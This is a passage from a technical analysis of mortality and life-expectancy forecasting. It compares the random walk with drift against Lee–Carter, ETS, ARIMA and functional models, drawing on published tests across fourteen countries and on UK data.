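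The better-known result comes from Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), which found that the highest national life expectancy in each year had risen by three months a year for 160 years. This record had repeatedly passed ceilings that experts had said were close. In the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), Oeppen and Vaupel argued that forecasters should extend this linear trend. The record would then reach 100 years in about six decades. If life expectancy for US women were one to ten years below the record in 2070, it would be 92.5 to 101.5 years, while the Social Security Administration was forecasting 83.9.

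Many official forecasters at the time had assumed that progress would slow. Oeppen and Vaupel cite a review of forecasts from 13 European Union countries in the early and mid-1990s. All 13 assumed slower improvement, and ten imposed an upper limit on life expectancy. Straight-line extrapolation easily beat forecasts like these, so part of its reputation comes from being compared with poor forecasts.

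Ronald Lee, co-inventor of the Lee–Carter method, questioned the straightness of the record in the same Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume. He calculated the average yearly gain in three periods:

| Period | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1950–2000 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

These averages allow a rough test of a 50-year forecast. A random walk with drift fitted to the record from 1840 to 1950 would have had a drift of about 0.25 for either sex. Its forecast for 2000 would have been about one year too high for women and about five years too high for men.

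Lee also fitted a curve to the women's record. Its slope more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. A 25-year moving average of the gains was less clear, and Lee thought one could argue for or against a straight line. He could not explain why the record had risen so steadily, so he saw no reason to think the rise should or should not continue.

Tommy Bengtsson, who edited the volume, doubted that a single process explained the line. Only five countries had held the record for more than a few years, and they had reached it in different ways. Norway and Sweden led in the mid-19th century because few of their children died of infectious diseases. New Zealand, which led for 57 of the 160 years, had a well-fed population with many healthy immigrants. By the 1980s, gains were levelling off in all the earlier leaders, and the line would have broken if Japan had not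 overtaken them. Life expectancy for Japanese women had risen from 60 years in 1950 to 80 in 1984.

Bengtsson expected Japan's gains in life expectancy to slow too. Only 60% of Japanese women born in 1935 reached 65, compared with 90% of Swedish women, so Japan's older women were a more selected and probably hardier group. There were also few of them relative to the working population that paid for their care. Both advantages would fade as later generations reached old age. On this view, extending the linear trend is reasonable for a country that is still catching up but too optimistic for one that already leads.

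*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply published by the French national institute for demographic studies, argues that the pace of gains in life expectancy has changed whenever their main source changed. Gains were slower while deaths from heart disease were falling than during the earlier fight against infectious diseases. But *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, found in 2021 that life expectancy in the best-performing countries had risen by almost 2.5 years per decade since about 1840.

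White's evidence matters more for forecasting a single country than the trend in record life expectancy, because the record can keep rising in a straight line even if each leading country slows down in turn. White's linear trends are for individual countries, but they cover only about 40 years, all before the recent slowdown.

### Why models of death rates lagged behind the line

Models of log death rates usually imply slowing gains in life expectancy, which puts them at a disadvantage when life expectancy rises steadily. Lee illustrated this with Swedish data. Starting from the 1861 death rates, he simulated 200 years in which the rate at each age fell at its average pace between 1861 and 1961. The simulated gains in life expectancy slowed markedly, unlike the recorded gains.

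The life expectancy record stayed linear because the age pattern of mortality decline changed. Death rates fell much faster among the young than among the old in the first half of the 20th century, but at similar rates at all ages above about 20 in the second half. Declines at older ages sped up just as child mortality became too low for further reductions to add much to life expectancy. The Lee–Carter method holds b(x) fixed, so it cannot produce this shift. As of 2002, its forecast for the United States implied that life expectancy would rise by 0.144 years per year up to 2030, while White expected about 0.22.

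In a comparison of five models, Bergeron Boucher and colleagues also found that models based on death rates or probabilities of death gave lower forecasts of life expectancy than those based on survival, the age distribution of deaths, or life expectancy. A random walk with drift on life expectancy can therefore beat a far more detailed model because its assumption about the trend suits the period, not because it has few parameters.

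### What an extra parameter costs

Having few parameters also limits estimation error. The average squared error of a forecast is the sum of the variance of future random errors, the squared bias, and the variance from estimating the parameters. An extra parameter can reduce the bias, but it adds estimation variance. With about 50 yearly values, the added variance is often larger than the reduction in squared bias.

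Suppose that the yearly gain in life expectancy, w(t), changes gradually:

w(t) = c + g(t − m) + e(t)

Here c is the average gain, g is the amount by which the gain changes each year, m is the midpoint of the fitting period, and e(t) is a random error with standard deviation σ. The random walk with drift leaves out g. A richer model estimates it by regression from T yearly gains, and the variance of the estimate is:

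12σ² / [T(T² − 1)]

With 50 gains and σ = 0.25 years, the standard error of g is 0.00245. That looks negligible, but the forecast multiplies it. Adding up the gains over the next h years gives:

forecast gain = hc + g × h(T + h)/2

The multiplier h(T + h)/2 is 300 after 10 years, 1,200 after 30 and 2,500 after 50. Leaving out g biases the forecast by g times this multiplier, while estimating g adds a standard deviation of 0.00245 times the multiplier. At every horizon, the extra parameter therefore improves the forecast only if the true g is larger in size than its own standard error. To pass that threshold, the yearly gain would have to fall from about 0.26 to 0.14 during the fitting period, or rise by as much.

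The next table shows the results if the slowdown is real but smaller (g = −0.0015). The gain then falls from about 0.24 to 0.16 over the 50 years and continues to fall at the same pace. All figures are in years of life expectancy, and the typical error is again the square root of the average squared error.

| Horizon | Size of the bias from ignoring g | Standard deviation from estimating g | Typical error, random walk with drift | Typical error, model with g |
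|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 30 years | 1.80 | 2.94 | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| 50 years | 3.75 | 6.12 | 4.51 | 6.62 |

The random walk with drift is the wrong model here, and its forecasts are too high on average, yet it is more accurate than the richer model at every horizon. If the slowdown were twice as fast, the richer model would be more accurate. Its typical error after 50 years would still be 6.62 years, compared with 7.91 for the random walk. A forecaster could seldom tell from the data which situation applied, because the slower of the two slowdowns is only 0.6 standard errors from zero.

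A longer series of 100 yearly gains would reduce the standard error of g to 0.00087, making even the smaller slowdown worth estimating. But the formula assumes that one pattern holds throughout the century. Shang and colleagues point out that structural changes in mortality during the 20th century make data from the distant past less relevant to current forecasts.

The drift easily passes the same test in a national series. Girosi and King's variance formula implies that the drift is worth including if its true value exceeds its standard error, σ/√T. With 50 annual gains, the standard error is 0.035 years per year, and a drift of 0.20 is nearly six times as large. This is why adding a drift to a random walk improves mortality forecasts so much, while adding further parameters often does not.

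In a short series for a small group, estimating even the drift can make forecasts worse. If yearly changes in life expectancy had a standard deviation of one year, a drift estimated from 20 of them would have a standard error of 0.22 years. *Forecasting Fertility and Mortality by Race/Ethnicity and Gender* (Pang and McElroy, 2014) used 21 years of US data for five racial and ethnic groups, with mortality also split by sex, and forecast overall fertility and mortality with ARIMA(1,1,0) models. Pang and McElroy preferred the versions without drift because those with drift sometimes produced implausible forecasts. This judgment of plausibility is weaker evidence than a test against later outcomes.

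### How close Lee–Carter is to the benchmark

Some elaborate models gain little because they make nearly the same forecast. Write f(x,t) for the log death rate that the Lee–Carter method fits at age x in year t, so that f(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t). The random walk with drift for the index gives d = [k(n) − k(1)] / (n − 1), and the forecast h years ahead is:

a(x) + b(x)[k(n) + hd]

= f(x,n) + h × b(x)[k(n) − k(1)] / (n − 1)

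= f(x,n) + h × [f(x,n) − f(x,1)] / (n − 1)

In the Lee-Carter model, the random walk with drift forecast at each age extends the line through the first and last fitted values. Alho (1992), commenting on Lee and Carter's article, used a transparent ruler to try other observation periods and concluded that the published 95% intervals might be too narrow.

A separate random walk with drift at each age uses the same formula, with the observed log death rate y(x,t) in place of the fitted one. If r(x,t) = y(x,t) − f(x,t) is the part that Lee–Carter fails to fit, the separate forecast exceeds the Lee–Carter forecast by:

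r(x,n) + h × [r(x,n) − r(x,1)] / (n − 1)

The difference between the separate and Lee–Carter forecasts depends only on the fitting errors in the first and last years. Suppose the observed log death rate is 0.05 below the fitted value in the first year and 0.05 above it in the last, 50 years later. The separate forecast of the death rate is then about 5% higher than the Lee–Carter forecast after one year and 16% higher after 50. If the observed log rate were 0.05 above the fitted value in both years, the difference would stay at about 5%.

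These errors are small when a single index captures most of the variation in death rates. Girosi and King found that one component accounted for 93% of the variation in log death rates from all causes among US men between 1950 and 2000. It accounted for only 38% of the variation in lung cancer mortality among Swedish men, and 37% for homicide. The two methods can differ much more in such cases, but Girosi and King would not expect Lee–Carter to forecast them well, since it leaves out almost two-thirds of the variation.

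Adding components can bring a model's forecast closer to the benchmark. With enough components, principal component analysis reproduces the observed log death rates exactly. If every component follows its own random walk with drift, the drifts add up to the observed average change at each age, and the forecast is identical to that from a separate random walk with drift at each age. Models with two or three components, each with its own drift, fall between Lee–Carter and the separate random walks.

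William Bell's 1997 comparison fits this algebra. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (Meseguer, 2008) reports that, in Bell's comparison, a random walk with drift at each age gave better short-term forecasts than any of several methods that modelled the ages jointly. The test covered only short horizons, so it provides little evidence about forecasts 30 or 50 years ahead, where differences between the slopes matter most.

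Meseguer ran a similar comparison on 16 industrialized countries, using death rates for both sexes combined in 21 age groups. One model was a version of Lee–Carter that started from the latest observed death rates. In the other, the yearly percentage improvement at each age depended on the previous year's improvement and gradually returned to its average. This second model is close to an ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant, so its long-run path resembles that of a random walk with drift.

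The two models' point forecasts were fairly close and wrong in the same direction. Death rates were usually lower than forecast, especially from age 65 upwards, and most life expectancy forecasts were too low. Both models project the average pace of past improvement, so neither projected the faster improvement at older ages.

### The advantage of starting from the last observation

Lee–Carter forecasts have a jump-off error because they start from fitted death rates rather than observed ones. Shang and colleagues report that Lee and Miller found in 2001 that this error was 0.6 years of life expectancy for men and women combined, which equals three years of progress if life expectancy rises by 0.2 years annually. Lee and Miller removed the error by starting from the observed rates, as a random walk with drift always does.

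The correction matters most at short horizons. If the starting point of a random walk with drift, estimated from 50 yearly changes with σ = 0.25, is moved by 0.6 years, the typical error rises from 0.25 to 0.65 years one year ahead, from 0.87 to 1.05 ten years ahead, and only from 2.50 to 2.57 fifty years ahead. When an uncorrected model is less accurate than the benchmark one year ahead, its starting point may be the whole reason, so the result says little about which method has the better long-run trend.

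Bell also supported the correction, and Meseguer reports that it improved his short-term forecasts dramatically. Pang and McElroy describe one way in which Bell proposed to make it: keep every principal component, but hold all except the first at their last observed values. The forecast then becomes:

y(x,n) + h × b(x)d

When a Lee–Carter forecast starts from the last observed death rates, as separate random walks with drift for each age do, the two methods differ only in how they estimate the slope at each age.

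Lee and Carter knew about the mismatch in 1992 but were wary of fixing it by starting from the observed values, because that could project peculiarities of the last year into the future. Lee later favoured this fix. The worry still applies when the last year is abnormal, because the fitted starting point may then be closer to the underlying level than the observed one.

Lee and Miller made a second change that affects the slope. They began the fitting period in 1950 because the age pattern of improvement was different before then. Girosi and King note that this works in some countries but not in others.

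### What forecasting competitions add

The Theta method won the M3 competition, one of the M-competitions. The organizers, led by Spyros Makridakis, concluded from the early rounds that statistically complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.

For mortality forecasting, the M3 results support simple methods in general more than the random walk with drift in particular. Most M3 series came from business and economics, where trends often fade or reverse, which favours methods that shrink the past trend, such as Theta and the damped trend.

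### Where separate forecasts by age go wrong

Separate random walks can give accurate forecasts at each age that are unreasonable when taken together. Suppose yearly changes in the log death rate have a standard deviation of 0.03 at two neighbouring ages and vary independently. With 50 changes, the standard error of the difference between the two drifts is 0.6 percentage points a year. An error of that size in the wrong direction makes the forecast death rate at the older age, which starts about 10% higher, fall below the rate at the younger age after about 16 years. If the changes at the two ages have a correlation of 0.9, most of the chance variation cancels out, and an error of one standard error takes about 50 years to reverse the order.

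Lee–Carter forecasts have the same problem, even with more components. Pang and McElroy used several components, and their forecast curves by age became more jagged further into the future, so they smoothed the components. One version of the smoothing replaced the jaggedness with spurious humps, and a forecast 50 years ahead could have three distinct peaks. An insurer setting prices by age cannot tolerate such irregularity, but a forecaster who needs only life expectancy may tolerate some, because errors at different ages partly offset each other.

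Correlation between ages also determines how uncertain the forecast of overall mortality is. With 20 equally weighted age groups whose forecasts are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the average error is 22% of that for a single group if the errors are independent, and 90% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Treating the groups as independent in the second case would make the interval for overall mortality about four times too narrow. Lee–Carter prediction intervals that include only the uncertainty in k(t) instead assume that errors at all ages are perfectly correlated.

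A forecaster can correct the intervals without changing the point forecasts. In Meseguer's second model, each age had its own equation, but the simulated random shocks followed the correlations between ages in the past data. Both models' intervals for life expectancy were too wide. For death rates at the oldest ages and ratios of older to working-age people, Lee–Carter's intervals were much too narrow, while the second model's were too wide in most cases.

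A model can also link ages by forecasting a quantity with a fixed total. Shang and Haberman (2019), in *Forecasting age distribution of death counts*, modelled the ages at which 100,000 people in a life table die, so every death avoided at one age must occur at a later one. On Australian data from 1921 to 2014, this method gave more accurate forecasts 1 to 20 years ahead than two simple random walk methods, and also beat Lee–Carter. The fixed total may have helped because it adds structure without adding a parameter to estimate.

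## Which method forecast life expectancy best in fourteen countries?

The random walk with drift was, on average, the most accurate of the three benchmarks when Shang compared them with 11 other methods in 14 countries. At a ten-year horizon, its average error in life expectancy was 0.46 years for women and 0.96 years for men. Its advantage over ETS and ARIMA was clear for men but small for women. Its prediction intervals were far too wide in most countries.

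### How the test worked

The 14 countries are Australia, Canada, Denmark, England, Finland, France, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Scotland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Shang treated the two sexes separately, which gives 28 populations. The univariate methods were the three benchmarks and a random walk without drift. For each population, they forecast life expectancy directly at every age from 0 to 104, a total of 2,940 series.

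The other ten methods, all versions or extensions of the Lee–Carter method, forecast death rates and then convert them to life expectancy. The Lee–Miller version, which uses data from 1950 onwards and adjusts the yearly index to match life expectancy at birth, was the most successful of the ten.

The rolling-origin evaluation covered the test years 1988 to 2007. The ten-year-ahead error for one population averages 1,155 errors, one for each combination of 11 target years and 105 ages. These contain much less information than 1,155 independent errors would, because life expectancies at neighbouring ages rise and fall together.

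### Average errors

The table gives the MAFE in years of life expectancy, with every country counting equally.

| Method | Women, 1 year ahead | Women, 10 years ahead | Men, 1 year ahead | Men, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 0.158 | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.959 |
| ETS | 0.163 | 0.498 | 0.227 | 1.262 |
| ARIMA | 0.171 | 0.500 | 0.257 | 1.193 |
| Random walk without drift | 0.181 | 1.121 | 0.204 | 1.558 |
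| Lee–Miller | 0.173 | 0.426 | 0.168 | 0.995 |

Leaving out the drift raised the average error for women by only 0.02 years, or about eight days, in forecasts one year ahead, but more than doubled it in forecasts ten years ahead.

For women, the benchmarks ranked second, third and fourth of the 14 methods at ten years, behind Lee–Miller. For men, the random walk with drift ranked first, ARIMA fifth and ETS sixth. One year ahead, ETS and ARIMA were less accurate for men than a forecast of no change.

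The random walk with drift captured about 80% of the actual gain in life expectancy for women but only 40% for men, whose mortality was falling much faster than its long-run average. These shares come from comparing its bias with that of a random walk without drift, which repeats the last observation and so has a bias equal to the actual gain. Averaged over all ages and countries, that gain was 1.11 years per decade for women and 1.53 for men. The random walk with drift had a bias of 0.23 years for women and 0.92 for men, so it forecast gains of 0.88 and 0.60 years. Nearly all of the error for men came from forecasts that were too low.

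The same calculation is not possible for ETS because its published ten-year bias is identical to its average error in all 28 populations, which is probably a copying mistake. Shang's statement that ETS forecasts for women were too low in every country is based on these figures.

The Lee–Miller results for men also contain a mistake. The published error for Iceland is 0.9953 years, exactly the average error of the other 13 countries, so the overall figure of 0.995 in effect leaves Iceland out. Iceland's published bias is 2.53 years, and an average error can't be smaller than the bias. If that bias is correct, the Lee–Miller average for men is at least 1.10 years. In the other 13 countries, the random walk with drift had an average error of 0.978 years, slightly below Lee–Miller's 0.995.

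The one-year figure for men has the same problem. Lee–Miller appears slightly ahead of the random walk with drift (0.168 versus 0.170 years), but without Iceland the random walk is ahead (0.151 versus 0.168 years).

For women, Iceland has the opposite effect, because including it in the averages understates Lee–Miller's lead over the random walk with drift. Lee–Miller's error for Icelandic women was 1.53 years, nearly three times its error in any other country. Without Iceland, its average error falls to 0.341 years, against 0.460 for the random walk with drift. Lee–Miller was the more accurate of the two in ten of the 14 countries.

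### Results by country

The next table gives each country's ten-year MAFE and the year its data begin. The three benchmarks used the whole series.

| Country | Data begin | Women: random walk with drift | Women: ETS | Women: ARIMA | Men: random walk with drift | Men: ETS | Men: ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1921 | 0.628 | 0.467 | 0.633 | 1.425 | 0.833 | 1.170 |
| Canada | 1921 | 0.376 | 0.452 | 0.383 | 1.023 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
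| Denmark | 1835 | 0.477 | 0.579 | 0.445 | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.896 |
| England | 1841 | 0.288 | 0.346 | 0.329 | 1.009 | 0.934 | 1.134 |
| Finland | 1878 | 0.609 | 0.528 | 0.658 | 1.132 | 1.862 | 1.753 |
| France | 1816 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 1.028 | 1.506 | 1.525 |
| Iceland | 1838 | 0.431 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.721 | 1.622 | 1.152 |
| Italy | 1872 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.660 | 0.978 | 1.665 | 1.953 |
| Netherlands | 1850 | 0.482 | 0.538 | 0.676 | 0.723 | 1.337 | 0.734 |
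| Norway | 1846 | 0.471 | 0.448 | 0.455 | 1.188 | 1.670 | 1.225 |
| Scotland | 1855 | 0.507 | 0.349 | 0.573 | 1.056 | 1.211 | 1.206 |
| Spain | 1908 | 0.440 | 0.494 | 0.523 | 0.357 | 1.024 | 0.757 |
| Sweden | 1751 | 0.432 | 0.975 | 0.271 | 1.062 | 1.520 | 1.489 |
| Switzerland | 1876 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.354 | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.948 |

For women, the random walk with drift was the most accurate of the three in seven countries, ETS in five and ARIMA in two. For men, the random walk with drift was best in ten countries and ETS in four, while ARIMA was never best.

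For women, whether the random walk with drift or ETS comes first can depend on the choice of countries and weights. The random walk's lead comes almost entirely from Sweden. Without Sweden, the average errors are 0.460 years for the random walk and 0.462 for ETS. Weighting countries by population puts ETS slightly ahead, with an average error of 0.432 years against 0.438, but that lead depends on France, which has 19% of the weight and where the ETS error was half that of the random walk. Without France, the weighted averages are 0.425 for the random walk and 0.474 for ETS.

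The result for men is more robust. The population-weighted average errors are 0.934 years for the random walk with drift, 1.218 for ETS and 1.259 for ARIMA, and no single country accounts for gaps that large.

ETS probably did badly for men because it often forecast little or no gain. In six countries (Finland, France, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) its error was larger than that of the random walk without drift, which forecasts no change. Men's life expectancy rose in all 14 countries, so adding even a modest gain to the last observation should have beaten that forecast. Simple exponential smoothing would give results like these, because its flat forecast tends to start slightly below the last observation when the series is rising. The same seems to have happened with Swedish women, for whom the error was 0.97 years with ETS and 0.92 with the random walk without drift.

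Wars and epidemics in the older data may explain why the software left out the trend, because a gain of 0.2 years is hard to detect in a series that sometimes moves by several years at once. The width of the random walk's prediction intervals roughly indicates the size of these swings. In Finland, the interval for men was 2.5 times as wide as that for women, as we would expect if wartime deaths among men dominate the estimate of yearly variation. In Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, the two intervals were almost equally wide.

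The random walk with drift always includes a trend, however noisy the data, because it has no such selection step. In this test, even a drift that was much too small gave better forecasts than no drift.

ETS and ARIMA both beat the random walk with drift for men in Australia and Canada, which have the shortest series, beginning in 1921. Having less old data in the fitting period may have helped automatic selection find the recent trend. But two countries are too few to establish this, and the same methods did not do consistently better for women in those countries.

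### How well the prediction intervals worked

Shang also calculated 80% prediction intervals. The next table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside them ten years ahead, calculated from the published country figures, and the intervals' average full width in years of life expectancy.

| Method | Women: coverage | Women: width | Men: coverage | Men: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 99.9% | 6.6 | 88% | 7.5 |
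| ETS | 89% | 2.8 | 63% | 4.1 |
| ARIMA | 84% | 2.5 | 57% | 3.4 |
| Lee–Miller | 73% | 1.2 | 25% | 1.3 |

For women, the random walk's intervals contained every outcome in 12 of the 14 countries and more than 99% in the other two. ARIMA's coverage came closest to the intended 80%, and its intervals were less than half as wide.

ARIMA would also have had the better interval score for women, although Shang did not calculate one. The random walk's intervals almost never missed, so their score would be about their width, 6.6 years. ARIMA's intervals were 4.0 years narrower and missed about 16% of outcomes. The score penalizes each miss by ten times its distance from the interval, so ARIMA's misses would have to average about 2.4 years to cancel out the advantage. Misses that large are unlikely with an average forecast error of only 0.50 years.

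ARIMA's coverage varied widely between countries, which its average does not show. Its intervals for women contained 61% of outcomes in Australia, exactly 80% in Canada and 99% in Sweden. Shang therefore ranked the methods by the average distance between their coverage in each country and 80%. For women, ARIMA was off by 10 percentage points, ETS by 11 and the random walk with drift by 20. For men, the order was reversed, with the random walk off by 19 points, ETS by 23 and ARIMA by 29.

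The random walk's intervals were too wide because of the long fitting periods. The method estimates a single standard deviation from all past yearly changes and assumes that future changes will vary as much. Sweden's estimate therefore reflects the epidemics and harvest failures of the 18th and 19th centuries. One year ahead, the 80% interval for Swedish women extended 1.35 years on either side of the forecast, although the average error was only 0.13 years. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval should extend about 1.6 times the average error, or 0.21 years, so it was more than six times too wide. For Canadian women, whose data begin in 1921, the interval was about 2.4 times too wide.

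The ten-year intervals for men in Australia and Canada lacked that extra width, extending only 1.36 and 0.91 years either side of the forecast. The forecasts were too low by 1.42 and 1.00 years on average, and the intervals contained only 41% and 42% of outcomes. The forecasts for Swedish men had a similar bias of 1.05 years, but their interval extended 4.63 years either side and contained every outcome. In countries with long series, the volatility of earlier centuries widened the intervals, which happened to compensate for a drift that was too small. A forecaster who shortens the fitting period to estimate yearly variation more realistically can't count on the same coverage.

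The intervals for men also show that one-year coverage is a poor guide to coverage at longer horizons. One year ahead, ETS intervals contained 95% of outcomes for men and ARIMA intervals 94%, well above the intended 80%. Ten years ahead, they contained only 63% and 57%, because an error in the yearly trend adds up over time.

Lee–Miller's 80% intervals were much too narrow for men, containing only a quarter of outcomes. They reflect the relatively calm decades after 1950 and account for uncertainty only in the future course of the index and in the part of the death rates that the model does not fit. Intervals this narrow are of little use to a pension scheme, even when the point forecast is among the most accurate available.

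### Combining two forecasts

Different methods make different errors, so averaging their forecasts can cancel some of them. Shang combined the random walk with drift and Lee–Miller, weighting each in inverse proportion to its average error in 1968–1987, before the test years began. For example, errors of 0.4 and 0.6 years would give weights of 60% and 40%. Shang also tried three ways of combining all 14 methods.

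| Ten-year forecast | MAFE, women | MAFE, men |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift alone | 0.458 | 0.959 |
| Lee–Miller alone | 0.426 | 0.995 |
| These two combined | 0.326 | 0.873 |
| All 14, weighted by fit to past data | 0.481 | 1.201 |
| All 14, weighted by past accuracy | 0.530 | 1.313 |
| All 14, weighted equally | 0.626 | 1.363 |

All three ways of combining all 14 methods were less accurate than the random walk with drift alone. Several of the methods were very inaccurate, and even weights based on past accuracy gave them too much influence.

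The two-method combination looks much better, with an error 24% lower than the better single method's for women and 9% lower for men. One year ahead, the gain was negligible. For women, the combination's error was 0.157 years, compared with 0.158 for the random walk with drift.

The published country figures give reason to doubt the ten-year gain. In 18 of the 28 populations, the combined forecast's error is within 0.0001 years of the more accurate method's error, which should almost never happen when two different forecasts are averaged. Nearly all the men's forecasts from both methods were too low, so the error of a weighted average should usually fall between the two methods' errors. With roughly equal weights, the average error for men should be about 0.97 or 0.98 years, not 0.873.

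Choosing the more accurate of the two methods in each country after seeing the test results would give average errors of 0.337 years for women and 0.873 for men. The published combination has almost the same errors as this choice made with hindsight. Weights close to 0% or 100% could produce the same pattern, but weights based on inverse errors would be that extreme only if one method had been hundreds of times more accurate than the other in the earlier period. In at least a few countries, weights based on earlier years should also have favoured the method that was less accurate in the test.

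Some of the improvement for women may still be real. In seven countries, averaging the two methods' forecasts for women gave a smaller error than either method alone. In Sweden, the random walk's forecasts were too low by 0.42 years on average and Lee–Miller's were too high by 0.18. Averaging them cancelled much of the error and left 0.14 years, compared with 0.43 for the random walk and 0.23 for Lee–Miller. For men, both methods usually erred in the same direction, so averaging cancelled little of the error.

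Shang and Haberman (2018), in *Model confidence sets and forecast combination*, point out that when the weights in a forecast combination come from limited data, the worst model often gets a small weight instead of none. They used a statistical test to remove the less accurate models and then gave the rest equal weights. For Japanese death rates from age 60 upwards, this gave the smallest interval forecast errors, especially for men. All the models they combined describe mortality by age, so the study does not show whether adding a univariate forecast of life expectancy would help.

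### Would another test give the same ranking?

Shang did not test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant, because the countries and years were few and not a random sample. Counting wins gives a rough idea. In ten-year-ahead forecasts for men, the random walk with drift beat ARIMA in 12 of 14 countries and ETS in ten. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 12 or more wins would happen 0.6% of the time and ten or more 9% of the time. For women, the random walk beat ETS in nine countries, and nine or more wins would happen 21% of the time. Mortality trends in these countries are related, so even the result against ARIMA is less conclusive than the 0.6% suggests.

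*Statistically tested comparisons of the accuracy of forecasting methods* (2015) later applied significance tests to data from 20 countries. But it compared methods based on principal components, so it does not establish how the three benchmarks rank.

All of Shang's ten-year forecasts were for 1997 to 2007, a single period in which men's life expectancy rose unusually fast. Results from other periods can be very different. In *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)*'s rolling-origin evaluation, the same drift-based model had an average error of 1.94 years for forecasts made from 1980 and 0.73 years for those made from 2010.

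The methods also used different fitting periods. Lee–Miller's better results for women could come from its later start, and a random walk with drift fitted from 1950 might have matched them.

An earlier test by Shang and colleagues shows how much the first year of the fitting data affects the forecasts. They used the same 14 countries but forecast only life expectancy at birth, with test years from 1975 to 2004. They fitted the random walk with drift once to each full series and once to the data from 1950 onward. The table gives the average bias of the ten-year-ahead forecasts, in years of life expectancy. A negative figure means the forecasts were too high.

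| Fitting period | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Full series | −1.27 | −0.40 |
| From 1950 | −0.77 | +0.43 |

Starting the fitting period in 1950 shifted the men's forecasts by 0.83 years, from too high to too low. That is more than twice the gap between the best and worst benchmarks for men in the later study. For forecasts one year ahead, the two fitting periods gave almost identical average errors for men, 0.216 and 0.218 years.

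The full-series forecasts for women in that test were 1.27 years too high on average, so their average error was at least that large. Shang's later figure for women is only 0.46 years, and those forecasts were slightly too low. Part of the difference must come from the different test years, but averaging over all ages probably matters too. The long-run drift at birth is too high for recent decades because it includes the large gains since the 19th century from falling child mortality, which can't be repeated. At older ages, the long-run drift is too low because life expectancy barely rose for much of the same period. An average over ages 0 to 104 includes both kinds of error, and most of those ages are adult.

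Shang's ranking is therefore best read as a ranking for remaining life expectancy across all ages. The methods could rank differently for life expectancy at birth, particularly when the fitting period includes 19th-century data.

The two studies also produced opposite rankings of the random walk with drift and one of the richer models, the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method, which smooths death rates across ages, uses several principal components and gives recent years more weight. In the earlier study, the Hyndman–Ullah method's population-weighted error for women one year ahead was 0.167 years, compared with 0.198 for the random walk. In the later study, the error was 0.153 years for the Hyndman–Ullah method and 0.136 for the random walk.

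## Which method works best inside a model of mortality by age?

Models of mortality by age reduce each year's death rates to a few numbers, then forecast those numbers with a univariate method, which can be any of the three benchmarks. A researcher can change only that method, so any difference in accuracy comes from it. In the two main tests of this kind, ARIMA had the smallest errors for women's life expectancy and the random walk with drift had the smallest for men's. But both tests come from one researcher and cover the same decades, and the pattern is weaker in shorter series.

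### How a few scores replace a hundred death rates

Functional models treat each year's log death rates as a smooth curve across ages. The Hyndman–Ullah method, the best known of them, extends the Lee–Carter equation:

log m(x,t) = μ(x) + s₁(t)p₁(x) + s₂(t)p₂(x) + … + error

Here μ(x) is the average curve. Each principal component p(x) is a pattern of change across ages, and its score s(t) measures how strongly that pattern is present in year t. With a single component and no smoothing, this is the Lee–Carter model, and the score is the index k(t). A forecast takes four steps:

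1. Smooth each year's log death rates across ages.
2. Estimate the average curve and the components, and calculate every year's scores.
3. Forecast each series of scores with a univariate method.
4. Put the forecast scores back into the equation and use a life table to convert the death rates into life expectancy.

Only step 3 changes when a researcher swaps the method.

The tests below use a multilevel version, which models women and men together. It splits each sex's curve into an overall average, a fixed difference for that sex, a trend that both sexes share, and a trend specific to that sex. Each trend has its own components and scores. In UK data, the shared trend accounts for about 95% of the variation for each sex. The forecast of the shared scores therefore sets the general pace of improvement, while the forecasts of the sex-specific scores mainly affect the gap between women and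 men.

If a sex-specific score has wandered without a clear direction, a random walk with drift still extends the line through its first and last values. Automatic ARIMA and ETS can select a flat forecast, which keeps the forecasts for the two sexes from diverging. A forecaster could use one method for the shared scores and another for the rest. Li and Lee's 2005 extension of Lee–Carter does this, using a random walk with drift for the shared index and, for each sex, a model that returns to its average. The tests of the multilevel model instead apply the same method to every score.

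### Three methods in one model of UK mortality

*Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (Shang, 2016) compared all three methods on UK data that begin in 1922. The test covered the last 30 years of data, with forecasts 1 to 30 years ahead from the first forecast origin, 1 to 29 years ahead from the next, and so on.

Shang used a robust model, which gives no weight to outlying years when estimating the components. Shang attributes these years largely to the world wars and the Spanish flu, but the data start after the First World War and the flu pandemic, so of these events only the Second World War can have had an effect. Shang tried four thresholds for excluding years and a standard version that excludes none. The strictest threshold, which would exclude about 10% of years in well-behaved data, gave the most accurate point forecasts. The table shows the results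 for life expectancy at birth, in years, alongside the standard version's error.

| Sex | Method | MAFE | Bias | Interval score | MAFE, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | ARIMA | 1.48 | +1.47 | 4.75 | 2.22 |
| Women | Random walk with drift | 1.59 | +1.58 | 8.04 | 2.53 |
| Women | ETS | 2.02 | +2.02 | 5.95 | 2.88 |
| Men | Random walk with drift | 1.76 | +1.71 | 8.18 | 2.47 |
| Men | ARIMA | 2.16 | +2.09 | 11.52 | 2.56 |
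| Men | ETS | 2.56 | +2.51 | 7.38 | 3.11 |

Excluding the outlying years mattered more than the choice between the two leading methods. It reduced the random walk's error for women by 0.94 years, while switching to ARIMA reduced it by another 0.11. However, Shang identified the best threshold from the test results, so a forecaster choosing one in advance might have gained less.

The three methods ranked in the same order for life expectancy at every threshold. This is weak confirmation, because all five versions use the same data and test years.

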